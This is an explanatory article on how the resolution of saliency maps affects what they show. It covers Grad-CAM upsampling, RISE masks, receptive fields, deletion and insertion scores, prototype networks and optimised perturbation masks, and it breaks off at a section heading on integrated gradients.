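# Choosing the resolution of saliency maps: enlarged coarse heatmaps and masks optimised at image resolution

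## What is the resolution of a saliency map?

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an array of values showing how much each part of an image mattered to a given output of a model. People who build or audit image-recognition systems use these maps to check what a system relied on, such as the tumour in an X-ray or a mark on the film. Software normally draws the map as a coloured overlay at the full size of the image, whether the method computed 49 values or more than 50,000. The number of values limits how small a detail the map can show and affects the scores researchers use to compare maps.

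### What the map explains

Most of the models in this literature are image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixels and return one probability for each class on a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reports that ImageNet's most widely used subset has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. Given a photograph of a goldfish, a network might return 0.90 for "goldfish" and spread the other 0.10 over the remaining 999 classes. These probabilities don't show which part of the photograph raised the one for "goldfish".

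A saliency map gives that location for one class at a time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. Both maps came from the same photograph and network, so a saliency map is always specific to an output as well as to an image.

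### From 224×224 pixels to a 7×7 grid

Many methods take their values from inside the network, where the grid is much coarser than the image. A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3×3, across its input and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, and each layer produces many, one per filter. At intervals the network shrinks the grid. Max pooling, the simplest way to do this, keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves both width and height. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that designers commonly double the number of feature maps at each halving. The network therefore loses detail about position and gains detail about content.

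Halving 224 five times gives 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which halve the resolution with five pooling layers. The fifth comes after the last convolution, so the last convolutional feature maps are 14×14. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the ResNet networks, which do most of this halving by moving filters two positions at a time. Their last convolutions work at 7×7. The network then averages each 7×7 map to a single number and computes the 1,000 class probabilities from those averages.

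Methods that use feature maps usually take the last ones, even though these have the lowest resolution. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that deep layers carry the features most closely tied to the classes, while a 56×56 layer nearer the input responds to edges and textures.

### Computed resolution and display size

The computed resolution of a saliency map is the size of the grid on which a method calculates its values, before any enlargement. The display size is the size at which the map appears over the image, usually the size of the image itself. The arithmetic for a 224×224 image is as follows.

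| Computed resolution | Values | Pixels per value | Share of the image per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 49 | 32×32 | 2.0% |
| 14×14 | 196 | 16×16 | 0.51% |
| 28×28 | 784 | 8×8 | 0.13% |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 1 | 0.002% |

A bird's eye ten pixels across covers about a tenth of the area of one cell in the 7×7 grid. If the eye was what mattered, the map can at best mark a 32×32-pixel block that also contains the beak and some of the sky. On the 28×28 grid, the same eye spans two or three cells in each direction.

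Software enlarges a computed map to the display size by upsampling, which fills in values between the cells. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value a weighted average of the nearest cells. An enlarged 7×7 map has 50,176 values on the screen, all determined by the original 49. The averaging gives such maps their soft, rounded look. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that its own maps grow smoother with depth because they start from smaller and smaller grids. The method in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) chooses and weights feature maps in a new way, but it still blurs the result slightly and resizes it to the input size, as earlier methods do.

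"Pixels per value" in the table describes only how the values are laid out over the image. Enlarging a heatmap places each value over the block of pixels beneath its cell, and *FAME* (2026) points out that this assumes only those pixels influenced the cell. In a deep layer, a cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, is wider than that block.

### Two routes to an image-sized map

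Some methods compute a coarse heatmap and enlarge it to the size of the image. The best-known is Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by the gradients of the class score and sums them to produce the heatmap.

The other, older route computes values at or near pixel level from the start. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) dates the first such maps to 2014, when Simonyan and colleagues published maps made by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to every input pixel, and dates the move to feature maps to 2016. Optimised masks can also take this route. A program searches a single image for the small region whose removal or preservation most affects the output.

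Some methods offer no choice of resolution. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), who compared several methods in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, could get only a 14×14 map from Grad-CAM on one VGG network and only a 7×7 map on a 50-layer ResNet. Integrated gradients, which adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave them only 224×224 maps. Their own optimised masks ran at five sizes from 7×7 to 224×224. Comparing a Grad-CAM map with a pixel-gradient map changes both the method and the resolution, so either could explain a difference between them. Testing the effect of resolution alone requires a method that runs at several sizes.

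### RISE, which fits neither route neatly

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, outputs a 224×224 map without ever enlarging a finished coarse one, yet coarse grids are what it works with. It treats the classifier as a closed box: hide random parts of the image, note the class probability, repeat thousands of times. In detail:

1. Draw a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
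2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 by bilinear interpolation, which turns its hard edges into gradual ones.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset, so that the cell boundaries fall in a different place each time.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
5. After all the runs, average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced.

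The value at pixel λ is then

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where *I* is the image, *Mᵢ* the *i*-th of *N* masks, *f* the class probability and 𝔼[*M*] the average mask value, here one half. Leaving aside the in-between values that interpolation creates, this is the mean probability over the runs in which the pixel was visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates it. Suppose there were only four masks. A pixel is visible in two of them, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and hidden in the two that give 0.2 and 0.1. Its value is (0.9 + 0.7) / (0.5 × 4) = 0.8. A pixel with the opposite pattern gets 0.15. In practice Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a VGG network and 8,000 for a ResNet.

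They started from small grids for two reasons. Switching individual pixels on and off at random produces speckled images, and small changes like these can sharply alter a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the content. There are also 2 to the power 50,176 such masks, far too many to sample well, compared with 2 to the power 49 for a 7×7 grid.

By the definition above, a RISE map has a resolution of 224×224, since the method computes a separate average for every pixel, and Qi and colleagues list it under that size. The random offsets also keep a fixed pattern of 49 blocks from appearing in the map. But seven cells spread over 256 pixels are each about 37 pixels wide, so adjacent pixels in a row differ by less than 3 per cent of the full range in any one mask. Averages of such masks cannot contain a sharp edge. A description of a RISE map should therefore give both the 224×224 output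 size and the 7×7 mask grid, and the grid is the better guide to how much detail to expect.

Shrinking the mask cells can make a saliency map more detailed, but it takes more masks to keep the noise down. Sakowicz (2022) tested a range of settings in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* and found that grids with fewer than about six cells a side converged quickly to accurate but coarse maps. Grids with more than twelve cells a side gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. A single random mask is also less likely to capture a whole feature when the cells are small.

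### Faithfulness and legibility

A saliency map can be faithful, legible, both or neither. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, regardless of what a person expects to see. Legibility is how easily and correctly a person can read it.

A faithful map can differ from the map a user expects because models do not always use what people would use. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier whose positive training X-rays all carry a small cross at the bottom. If the classifier learns to detect the cross, a map that highlights the cross is faithful, but a user looking for a tumour will call it a bad map. Birchfield trained a model of this kind by adding a 5×5 white square to the corner of every car photograph in a training set of cats and cars. The model scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. On the images with the square,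 the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square every time, and that of the pixel-gradient map 96% of the time, so both maps would have looked wrong to anyone who expected them to highlight the car.

Detailed maps can also mislead, in a way that is harder to notice. Some pixel-level methods draw crisp outlines of the object, and Qi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that two of these methods partly reconstruct the input image. The outline of the bird appears because the bird is in the photograph, whether or not the model used it. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a 2026 review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues also warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful. A finer grid makes such outlines possible, so sharpness is weak evidence that a map is right.

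Human annotations cannot settle the matter either. If a model recognised a car partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road, but a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car counts that as an error. Petsiuk and colleagues made this argument and proposed two scores that do not use human annotations.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Both scores measure the class probability as the image is changed in the order given by the map. Removing a pixel means replacing it with the corresponding pixel of a baseline image, a blank or heavily blurred picture to which the classifier gives a low probability for the class. RISE uses an unstated baseline. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) shows that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask amounts to replacing the hidden pixels with a constant colour.

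To compute the deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their value in the map, replaces them with baseline pixels from the highest rank down, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model used, the probability falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from the baseline image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

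Take an invented example with steps of 20%:

| Pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.214 and an insertion score of 0.686. If the probability had moved in a straight line between 0.90 and zero, both scores would have been 0.45.

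The choice of baseline affects the scores, so scores from papers with different baselines are not comparable. On a plain grey canvas, restored pixels form a shape with hard edges. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon, so they used a blurred baseline for insertion. They used a constant colour for deletion because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. With these baselines, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion for a 50-layer ResNet. Qi and colleagues ran RISE on the same type of network with a more heavily blurred baseline for both scores and got 0.120 and 0.564. They attribute the difference to the blur, though their sample of 5,000 images may account for some of it.

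In one test, smaller mask cells did not consistently make RISE more faithful, as measured by the deletion score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports RISE runs on photographs of manufactured goods with mask grids of 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32. For a small ResNet, the deletion score went from 0.886 to 0.893 to 0.839, a slight improvement at the finest grid. For a small vision transformer, a network that handles the image as a set of patches, it went from 0.656 to 0.989 to 0.914, much worse at both finer grids. The coarsest setting used 200 images and the other two only 50, and the test did not vary the number of masks. Given what Sakowicz found about noise, the finer grids may have needed more masks.

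## What happens when a coarse heatmap is enlarged to image size?

Grad-CAM computes a heatmap on the coarse grid of a feature map inside the network, and software then enlarges it to the size of the image. As a result, edges in the enlarged map follow the grid instead of the object. Enlarging also places each value over a small block of pixels, although a much larger part of the image may have produced it.

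### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a method that would work on any convolutional network without retraining. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only on networks that average each of their last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from the averages. Grad-CAM has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer. Call the value in row *i* and column *j* of the *k*-th map $A^k_{ij}$.
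2. Take the score $y^c$ of the class *c*, before the network turns scores into probabilities, and compute its gradient with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that one value changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each feature map. The result is that map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

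4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero. The function that does this last part is called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

5. Enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation.

To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose the class is "dog" and a layer has two 2×2 feature maps. The first map responds to dogs and has an average gradient of 0.5. The second responds to cats and has an average gradient of −0.4.

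| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 (weight −0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Negative values set to zero | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The cat in the bottom right lowers the "dog" score, and the last step removes it from the map. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested the effect of this step by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.65% with the negative values removed and 74.98% with them left in.

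On a ResNet, the first four steps involve very little approximation. The class score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map and averaging it loses nothing. Before negative values are removed, the 49 totals add up to the class score, apart from a constant. VGG networks have further layers between the last convolution and the score, so the gradient varies from cell to cell and a single weight per map is only an approximation. In both cases, the first four steps describe how cells contributed to the score, and only the fifth turns that into a picture of which pixels mattered.

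### Why the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, including early ones with much finer grids. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because it seemed the best compromise between content and position. Its feature maps respond to content directly relevant to the class, such as object parts, and still have the spatial layout that the later fully connected layers of a VGG network lack.

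Experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues supported the choice. In two networks, the earlier the layer a map came from, the worse it located a cat. On a 200-layer ResNet, their method located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last group of layers, which share one grid size, but failed in earlier groups with finer grids. One likely reason is that the method gives each feature map a single weight. An early map may respond to vertical edges everywhere in the picture, and no single weight can bring out a cat's edges while suppressing a fence's.

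In 2026 Domeniconi and colleagues found that common methods still give noisy and less class-specific maps at shallow layers. They also warned that enlarging a 7×7 or 14×14 map introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. Several newer methods try to recover some of the lost detail by combining layers.

The loss matters most when the question is about a detail. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "tiger cat". The heatmap covers the cat but is too coarse to show whether the stripes led to that particular label.

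### Where interpolation puts the edges

Take two neighbouring cells of a 7×7 map over a 224×224 image. The left cell has the value 1, the right cell has 0, and their centres lie 32 pixels apart. Bilinear interpolation joins the two values with a straight line, so at a distance of *d* pixels to the right of the left-hand centre the enlarged map has the value

$$v(d) = 1 - \frac{d}{32}$$

This gives 0.75 at 8 pixels, 0.5 at 16 and 0.25 at 24. The half-height contour, where a viewer might see the edge of the highlighted region, is at 16 pixels, exactly on the boundary between the two cells.

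Suppose the highlighted object is a bird that ends 4 pixels to the right of the left-hand centre. The contour is then 12 pixels outside the bird. If the bird instead ends 14 pixels to the right and the two cells still have the values 1 and 0, the contour stays in the same place, now 2 pixels outside the bird, because the formula doesn't use the position of the bird's edge.

It can have an indirect effect, because a different bird may produce different cell values. If the right-hand cell had the value 0.4, the enlarged map would fall to 0.5 at about 27 pixels instead of 16. But the map would look the same whether the cell reached 0.4 because more of the bird lies there or because a small part of the bird there matters a great deal.

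The threshold also moves the edge. To draw their boxes, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum. In the example with 1 and 0, this threshold puts the edge at 27 pixels, 11 pixels further out than the half-height contour.

Other kinds of interpolation change the transition between cells. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives every pixel the value of the closest cell, so the map looks tiled. Bicubic enlargement fits a smooth curve through four cells in each direction. The table compares the three methods for a row of cells with the value 1 on the left and 0 on the right, using one common version of the bicubic formula.

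| Distance from the cell boundary | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels left | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 16 pixels left (cell centre) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 pixels left | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| At the boundary | jumps from 1 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 pixels right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 16 pixels right (cell centre) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 pixels right | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

All three put the middle of the transition at the boundary. Bicubic enlargement also overshoots, which adds a faint peak and a faint dip that are absent from the computed values. Nearest-neighbour maps are ugly, but they make the size of the grid obvious.

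In two dimensions, bilinear enlargement adds shapes that are not in the coarse heatmap. Around a single cell with the value 1 in a field of zeros, the half-height contour extends 16 pixels horizontally and vertically but only about 13 pixels diagonally, so it looks like a rounded diamond. Faint creases run along the rows and columns through the cell's centre. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, reported rhombus and cross patterns in enlarged Grad-CAM maps and traced them to bilinear interpolation. A viewer could wrongly match these shapes to something in the photograph.

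### How much of the image a cell depends on

Better interpolation would not fix the second problem, which concerns what the cell values refer to. Each value in a deep feature map depends on its whole receptive field, and the receptive field grows with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in a network with a single path from input to output:

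$$r = 1 + g_1(k_1 - 1) + g_2(k_2 - 1) + \dots + g_L(k_L - 1)$$

Here $k_1$ is the width of the filter in the first of the *L* layers, and $g_1$ is the spacing, in image pixels, between neighbouring cells of the grid that the filter slides over. The other terms are defined in the same way for the later layers. Three 3×3 convolutions at full resolution, where the spacing is 1, give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) includes the same example. Each halving of the grid doubles the contribution of every later layer. After four halvings, one more 3×3 convolution adds 32 pixels.

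For VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide at the last convolution. Each cell of Grad-CAM's 14×14 map covers a block of 16×16 pixels in the enlarged heatmap, but a cell near the middle can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, which is about three quarters of the image's area and 150 times the block's. For a 50-layer ResNet, Araujo and colleagues report a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Each of the 49 cells can depend on every pixel, according to their formula for the receptive field's position.

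The blocks can also be off-centre from their cells' receptive fields. Counting pixels from zero, the ResNet's first cell has a block centred on pixel 15.5 but a receptive field centred on pixel 2. If the pixels at the centre of the field have the most influence, the enlarged map is about 13 pixels too far to the right and too far down. The same calculation for VGG-16 gives no such shift.

The pixels at the centre usually do have the most influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. With filters two pixels wide and four layers, five pixels in a row can reach the cell, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. As the layers multiply, the pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its standard deviation for *n* layers of equal-weight filters *k* pixels wide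 is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Fifteen layers of 3×3 filters have a receptive field 31 pixels wide, but most of the influence comes from a small area in the middle, with a standard deviation of only about 3.2 pixels. Luo and colleagues call this area the effective receptive field. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows linearly.

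The proof covers simplified networks, such as those with equal or random weights and no non-linear steps. In a trained ResNet for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues measured an effective receptive field about 150 pixels across, up from 100 before training, within a full receptive field 505 pixels wide. Each output cell spanned 16 image pixels, so the effective receptive field was about nine cells wide. An enlarged heatmap that draws the value over one cell makes the evidence look far more concentrated than it is.

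### Gaussian upsampling

Kim and colleagues proposed to enlarge heatmaps in a way that takes the effective receptive field into account. In their view, bilinear interpolation is arbitrary because it fills the gap between two cells without regard to which pixels the cells depend on. Gaussian upsampling spreads each cell's value over the image in a bell shape and adds up the contributions:

$$L^c_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij}\,\exp\left[-\left(\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} + \frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right)\right]$$

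where $(x_i, y_j)$ is the position of the cell in the image. To find the two widths, Kim and colleagues computed the gradients of VGG-16's last feature maps with respect to the pixels, averaged them over many images and fitted a Gaussian. The fit was very close ($R^2$ = 0.99), with standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels.

Those widths are large for a grid with cells 16 pixels apart. With bilinear interpolation, a cell's contribution falls to zero 16 pixels away, whereas with Gaussian upsampling it is still 88% of its peak at that distance and 60% at 32 pixels. The resulting maps are smoother and broader, and Kim and colleagues note that the method is not meant to increase resolution.

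Gaussian upsampling also uses the same average bell shape for every cell, image and class. If a cell responded to a beak at the left of its receptive field, the method would still spread the value evenly to both sides. The formula also does not divide by the total weight at each pixel, so pixels near the border, which have cells on only one side, come out darker than equally important pixels in the middle.

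Kim and colleagues tested the enlargement method separately from the weighting of the feature maps. They kept the half of the pixels with the highest values in each heatmap, masked the rest and measured the average fall in the network's confidence, where a smaller fall is better. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting. Extended-CAM, their own method, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average.

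| Weighting | Bilinear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.94% | 43.64% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.60% | 47.79% |
| Extended-CAM | 79.23% | 39.86% |

Gaussian upsampling improved Extended-CAM a lot, helped ordinary Grad-CAM a little and made Grad-CAM++ slightly worse. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences to smoothing. Averaging the gradients already smooths a map, so Grad-CAM with Gaussian upsampling is smoothed twice, while Extended-CAM with bilinear interpolation gets hardly any smoothing. When they gave Extended-CAM a narrower Gaussian of 20 pixels, its maps were much like Grad-CAM's.

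The results therefore show that the amount of smoothing matters, but they are weak evidence that the effective receptive field gives the right amount. The use of average drop as the measure is another reason for caution. On synthetic images where the relevant pixels were known, Domeniconi and colleagues found that average drop, in its usual form, tracked map quality less well than any other measure they tested.

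### A test on prototype networks

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether enlarged maps mark the right pixels. They studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images. Such a network might recognise a species because part of the photograph resembles the wing in a prototype, and it explains this to the user by showing the two patches side by side.

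The network compares each cell in the coarse grid of its last feature maps with the prototype, which gives a similarity map. The software then enlarges this map by cubic interpolation to find the patch to display. ProtoPNet enlarges the whole similarity map and keeps the top 5% of pixels, while ProtoTree sets every cell except the most similar one to zero before enlarging. Neither method corrects for the receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field's size but never uses it.

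Xu-Darme and colleagues compared these patches with two methods that start from the most similar cell and work back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image. They used ten copies and multiplied the result by the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the similarity score among the cells of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

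The images came from a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and another of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. For each map, Xu-Darme and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and recorded how much of the original similarity remained. They stopped at 2% because networks can behave unexpectedly on heavily altered images. On a 224×224 image, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell in a 7×7 grid.

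The result, multiplied by 10,000, is a deletion score for similarity instead of class probability. A score of 200 means that the removal had no effect, and lower scores are better. In each pair below, the first number is for prototypes and the second for patches of test images.

| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 74 / 136 | 77 / 139 |
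| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |

The enlarged maps did worst in every row. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes they scored 196 out of 200, so removing the pixels they ranked highest barely changed the similarity. The gaps were smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because its images were cropped closely, which makes it hard for any method to miss the bird.

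Xu-Darme and colleagues then used outlines of the birds to count how often a map appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5% of its highlighted pixels lay on the bird. With enlarged maps, this happened for 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its test patches. With PRP, it happened for 0.5% of each, which amounted to a single prototype. A user of the standard software would have concluded that the network often recognised birds by branches and sky, when in most of those cases it was responding to the bird.

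SmoothGrad gave 8.7% and 14.5%, well above PRP, so the true rate for ProtoTree is uncertain, although both methods put it far below the enlarged maps. Some of the apparent bias was real, since PRP still placed 10% of the prototypes on the background for ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 network, compared with 15.4% for enlargement. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite an example of the opposite error from earlier work by Gautam and colleagues, in which ProtoPNet's enlarged maps hid a real reliance on artefacts such as watermarks.

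Training can reduce the mismatch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that modifies the image and compares the similarity maps before and after. Adding a training objective that rewards spatial alignment made ProtoPNet's maps more consistent, especially when combined with training on partly masked images. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the trained network as well as on the interpolation.

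### How far this applies to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM has the same weakness in principle. It takes values from a deep layer with a wide receptive field and enlarges them without tracing them back to the pixels. So if the map highlights the branch beside a bird, the network may have used the branch, or a cell centred on the branch may have responded to the bird.

These numbers do not apply to Grad-CAM, which Xu-Darme and colleagues did not test. ProtoTree is an extreme case because it keeps only one cell, so if that cell is off the bird, the whole patch is too. Grad-CAM keeps every cell with a positive total and combines hundreds of feature maps, so a few misplaced cells matter less. The study also compared enlarged maps with maps made by different methods at a finer resolution, so some of the difference may come from the methods rather than the resolution.

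There is some evidence that Grad-CAM gets the rough location right. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with occlusion maps, which record how the output changes when a patch covers each part of the image in turn. On a model that answers questions about pictures, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the occlusion maps, compared with 0.42 for a pixel-level gradient method. Birchfield's experiment with the white square also supports this.

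These results support using an enlarged Grad-CAM map to see which part of the image mattered. They give much less support to interpreting the map's outline or using the map to tell which of two adjacent objects the network relied on. Showing that a network relies on the background requires a further test, such as covering the object and the background in turn.

### Patch-level maps in transformers

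Vision transformers also produce coarse maps, though they have no series of shrinking feature maps. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer, and an explanation usually has one value per token. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 map. This is the same size as Grad-CAM's map on a VGG network, so the enlargement is calculated in the same way.

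Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, often use larger images, so their grids are finer. Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, studied how such models recognise emotions from people's bodies. For one model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, they made heatmaps of attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each image token. They resized every image to 560×560 pixels, which the model divided into patches of 14×14 pixels, giving a 40×40 map.

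This is 33 times as many values as a 7×7 map has, but resizing the photograph also matters. If the original is 2,240 pixels wide, each patch covers 56×56 of its pixels. A detail may then be smaller than one cell of the map, and the resizing may have blurred it before the model received the image.

In a standard vision transformer, the link between a cell and its block of pixels is also weaker than in a convolutional network. Convolution builds up the receptive field gradually from neighbouring pixels, which is why the effective receptive field has a central peak. Attention lets each token take in information from any other token, at any distance in the image. Eshghi and colleagues list aligning tokens with pixels among the problems that remain difficult. Gaussian upsampling does not readily solve this, because it assumes that influence falls off with distance from the cell.

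Saim and colleagues report that, in their heatmaps, the model's attention stayed on the face even after they covered it, and they conclude that the model fails to attend to the rest of the body. They may be right, but the image tokens had already exchanged information before the language part of the model used them, so a token from the covered face could contain information about the shoulders or hands. Covering the hands as well and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

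## How is a mask optimised at a chosen resolution, and why can fine masks mislead?

An optimised mask is found by a search that can run on a grid of any size. But on a fine grid, the search can lower the class score by disrupting the image at a few points, and the mask then leaves out most of the evidence the model used.

### Score, size and smoothness

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, posed the search as a deletion game: find the smallest region whose removal stops the network from recognising the object. The mask *M* gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. A 1 keeps the pixel, and a 0 swaps in the baseline image, $\tilde{I}$. Qi and colleagues write the masked image as

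$$\Phi(I, M) = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{I}$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The program looks for the mask that minimises

$$f_c(\Phi(I, M)) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

The first term is the score for class *c* on the masked image, which falls when the mask hides something the network depends on. The second term, the size penalty, adds up how much the mask removes. Without it, the program could remove the whole image. The total variation penalty, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is larger for a scattered mask than for a compact one of the same size. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each penalty counts.

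In an invented example on a 28×28 grid, the class probability starts at 0.90. The penalty is 0.01 for each removed cell and 0.005 for each unit of difference between neighbouring cells.

| Mask | Class score | Size penalty | TV penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Everything removed | 0.00 | 7.84 | 0 | 7.84 |
| One 4×4 block over a bird's head | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
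| 16 separate cells | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The separate cells lower the score more than the block does and would win by 0.21 to 0.26 without the TV penalty. The penalty reverses the order because the 16 separate cells have 64 edges with their neighbours, while the block has only 16.

Fong and Vedaldi also cubed each difference. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step then adds 1 to the penalty, but the same drop spread over four equal steps adds 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The penalty is therefore lower for soft edges as well as for compact shapes.

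A mask of this kind describes an edit to the image, so anyone can test it by making a similar edit. For a photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask marked a spoon rather than the jar. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each in turn and found that blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They suggest that the "chocolate sauce" photographs in ImageNet contain more spoons than jars.

The search also produced masks that made no sense to a person. One added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another left a pole in place and added sharp-edged shapes to the sky, and the network no longer recognised the image. Networks can behave unexpectedly on unnatural images, so a search that only minimises the score tends to produce such images.

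Fong and Vedaldi took several precautions. They blurred the removed areas, because a flat colour or random noise creates sharper contrasts. They shifted the mask at random by up to three pixels, so that it couldn't depend on exact alignment. They added the TV penalty and optimised the mask on a 28×28 grid, which they enlarged eightfold and smoothed before applying it to the image. The 2017 mask therefore had only 784 free values at its standard settings, although Qi and colleagues describe it as having the same shape as the image.

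To test whether the masks still depended on some peculiar pattern, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The scores fell quickly whether the removed areas were filled with blur, noise or a constant colour, which is good evidence that the masks covered regions that mattered. However, the method didn't mark very small objects well, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and TV penalties.

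### Searching with integrated gradients

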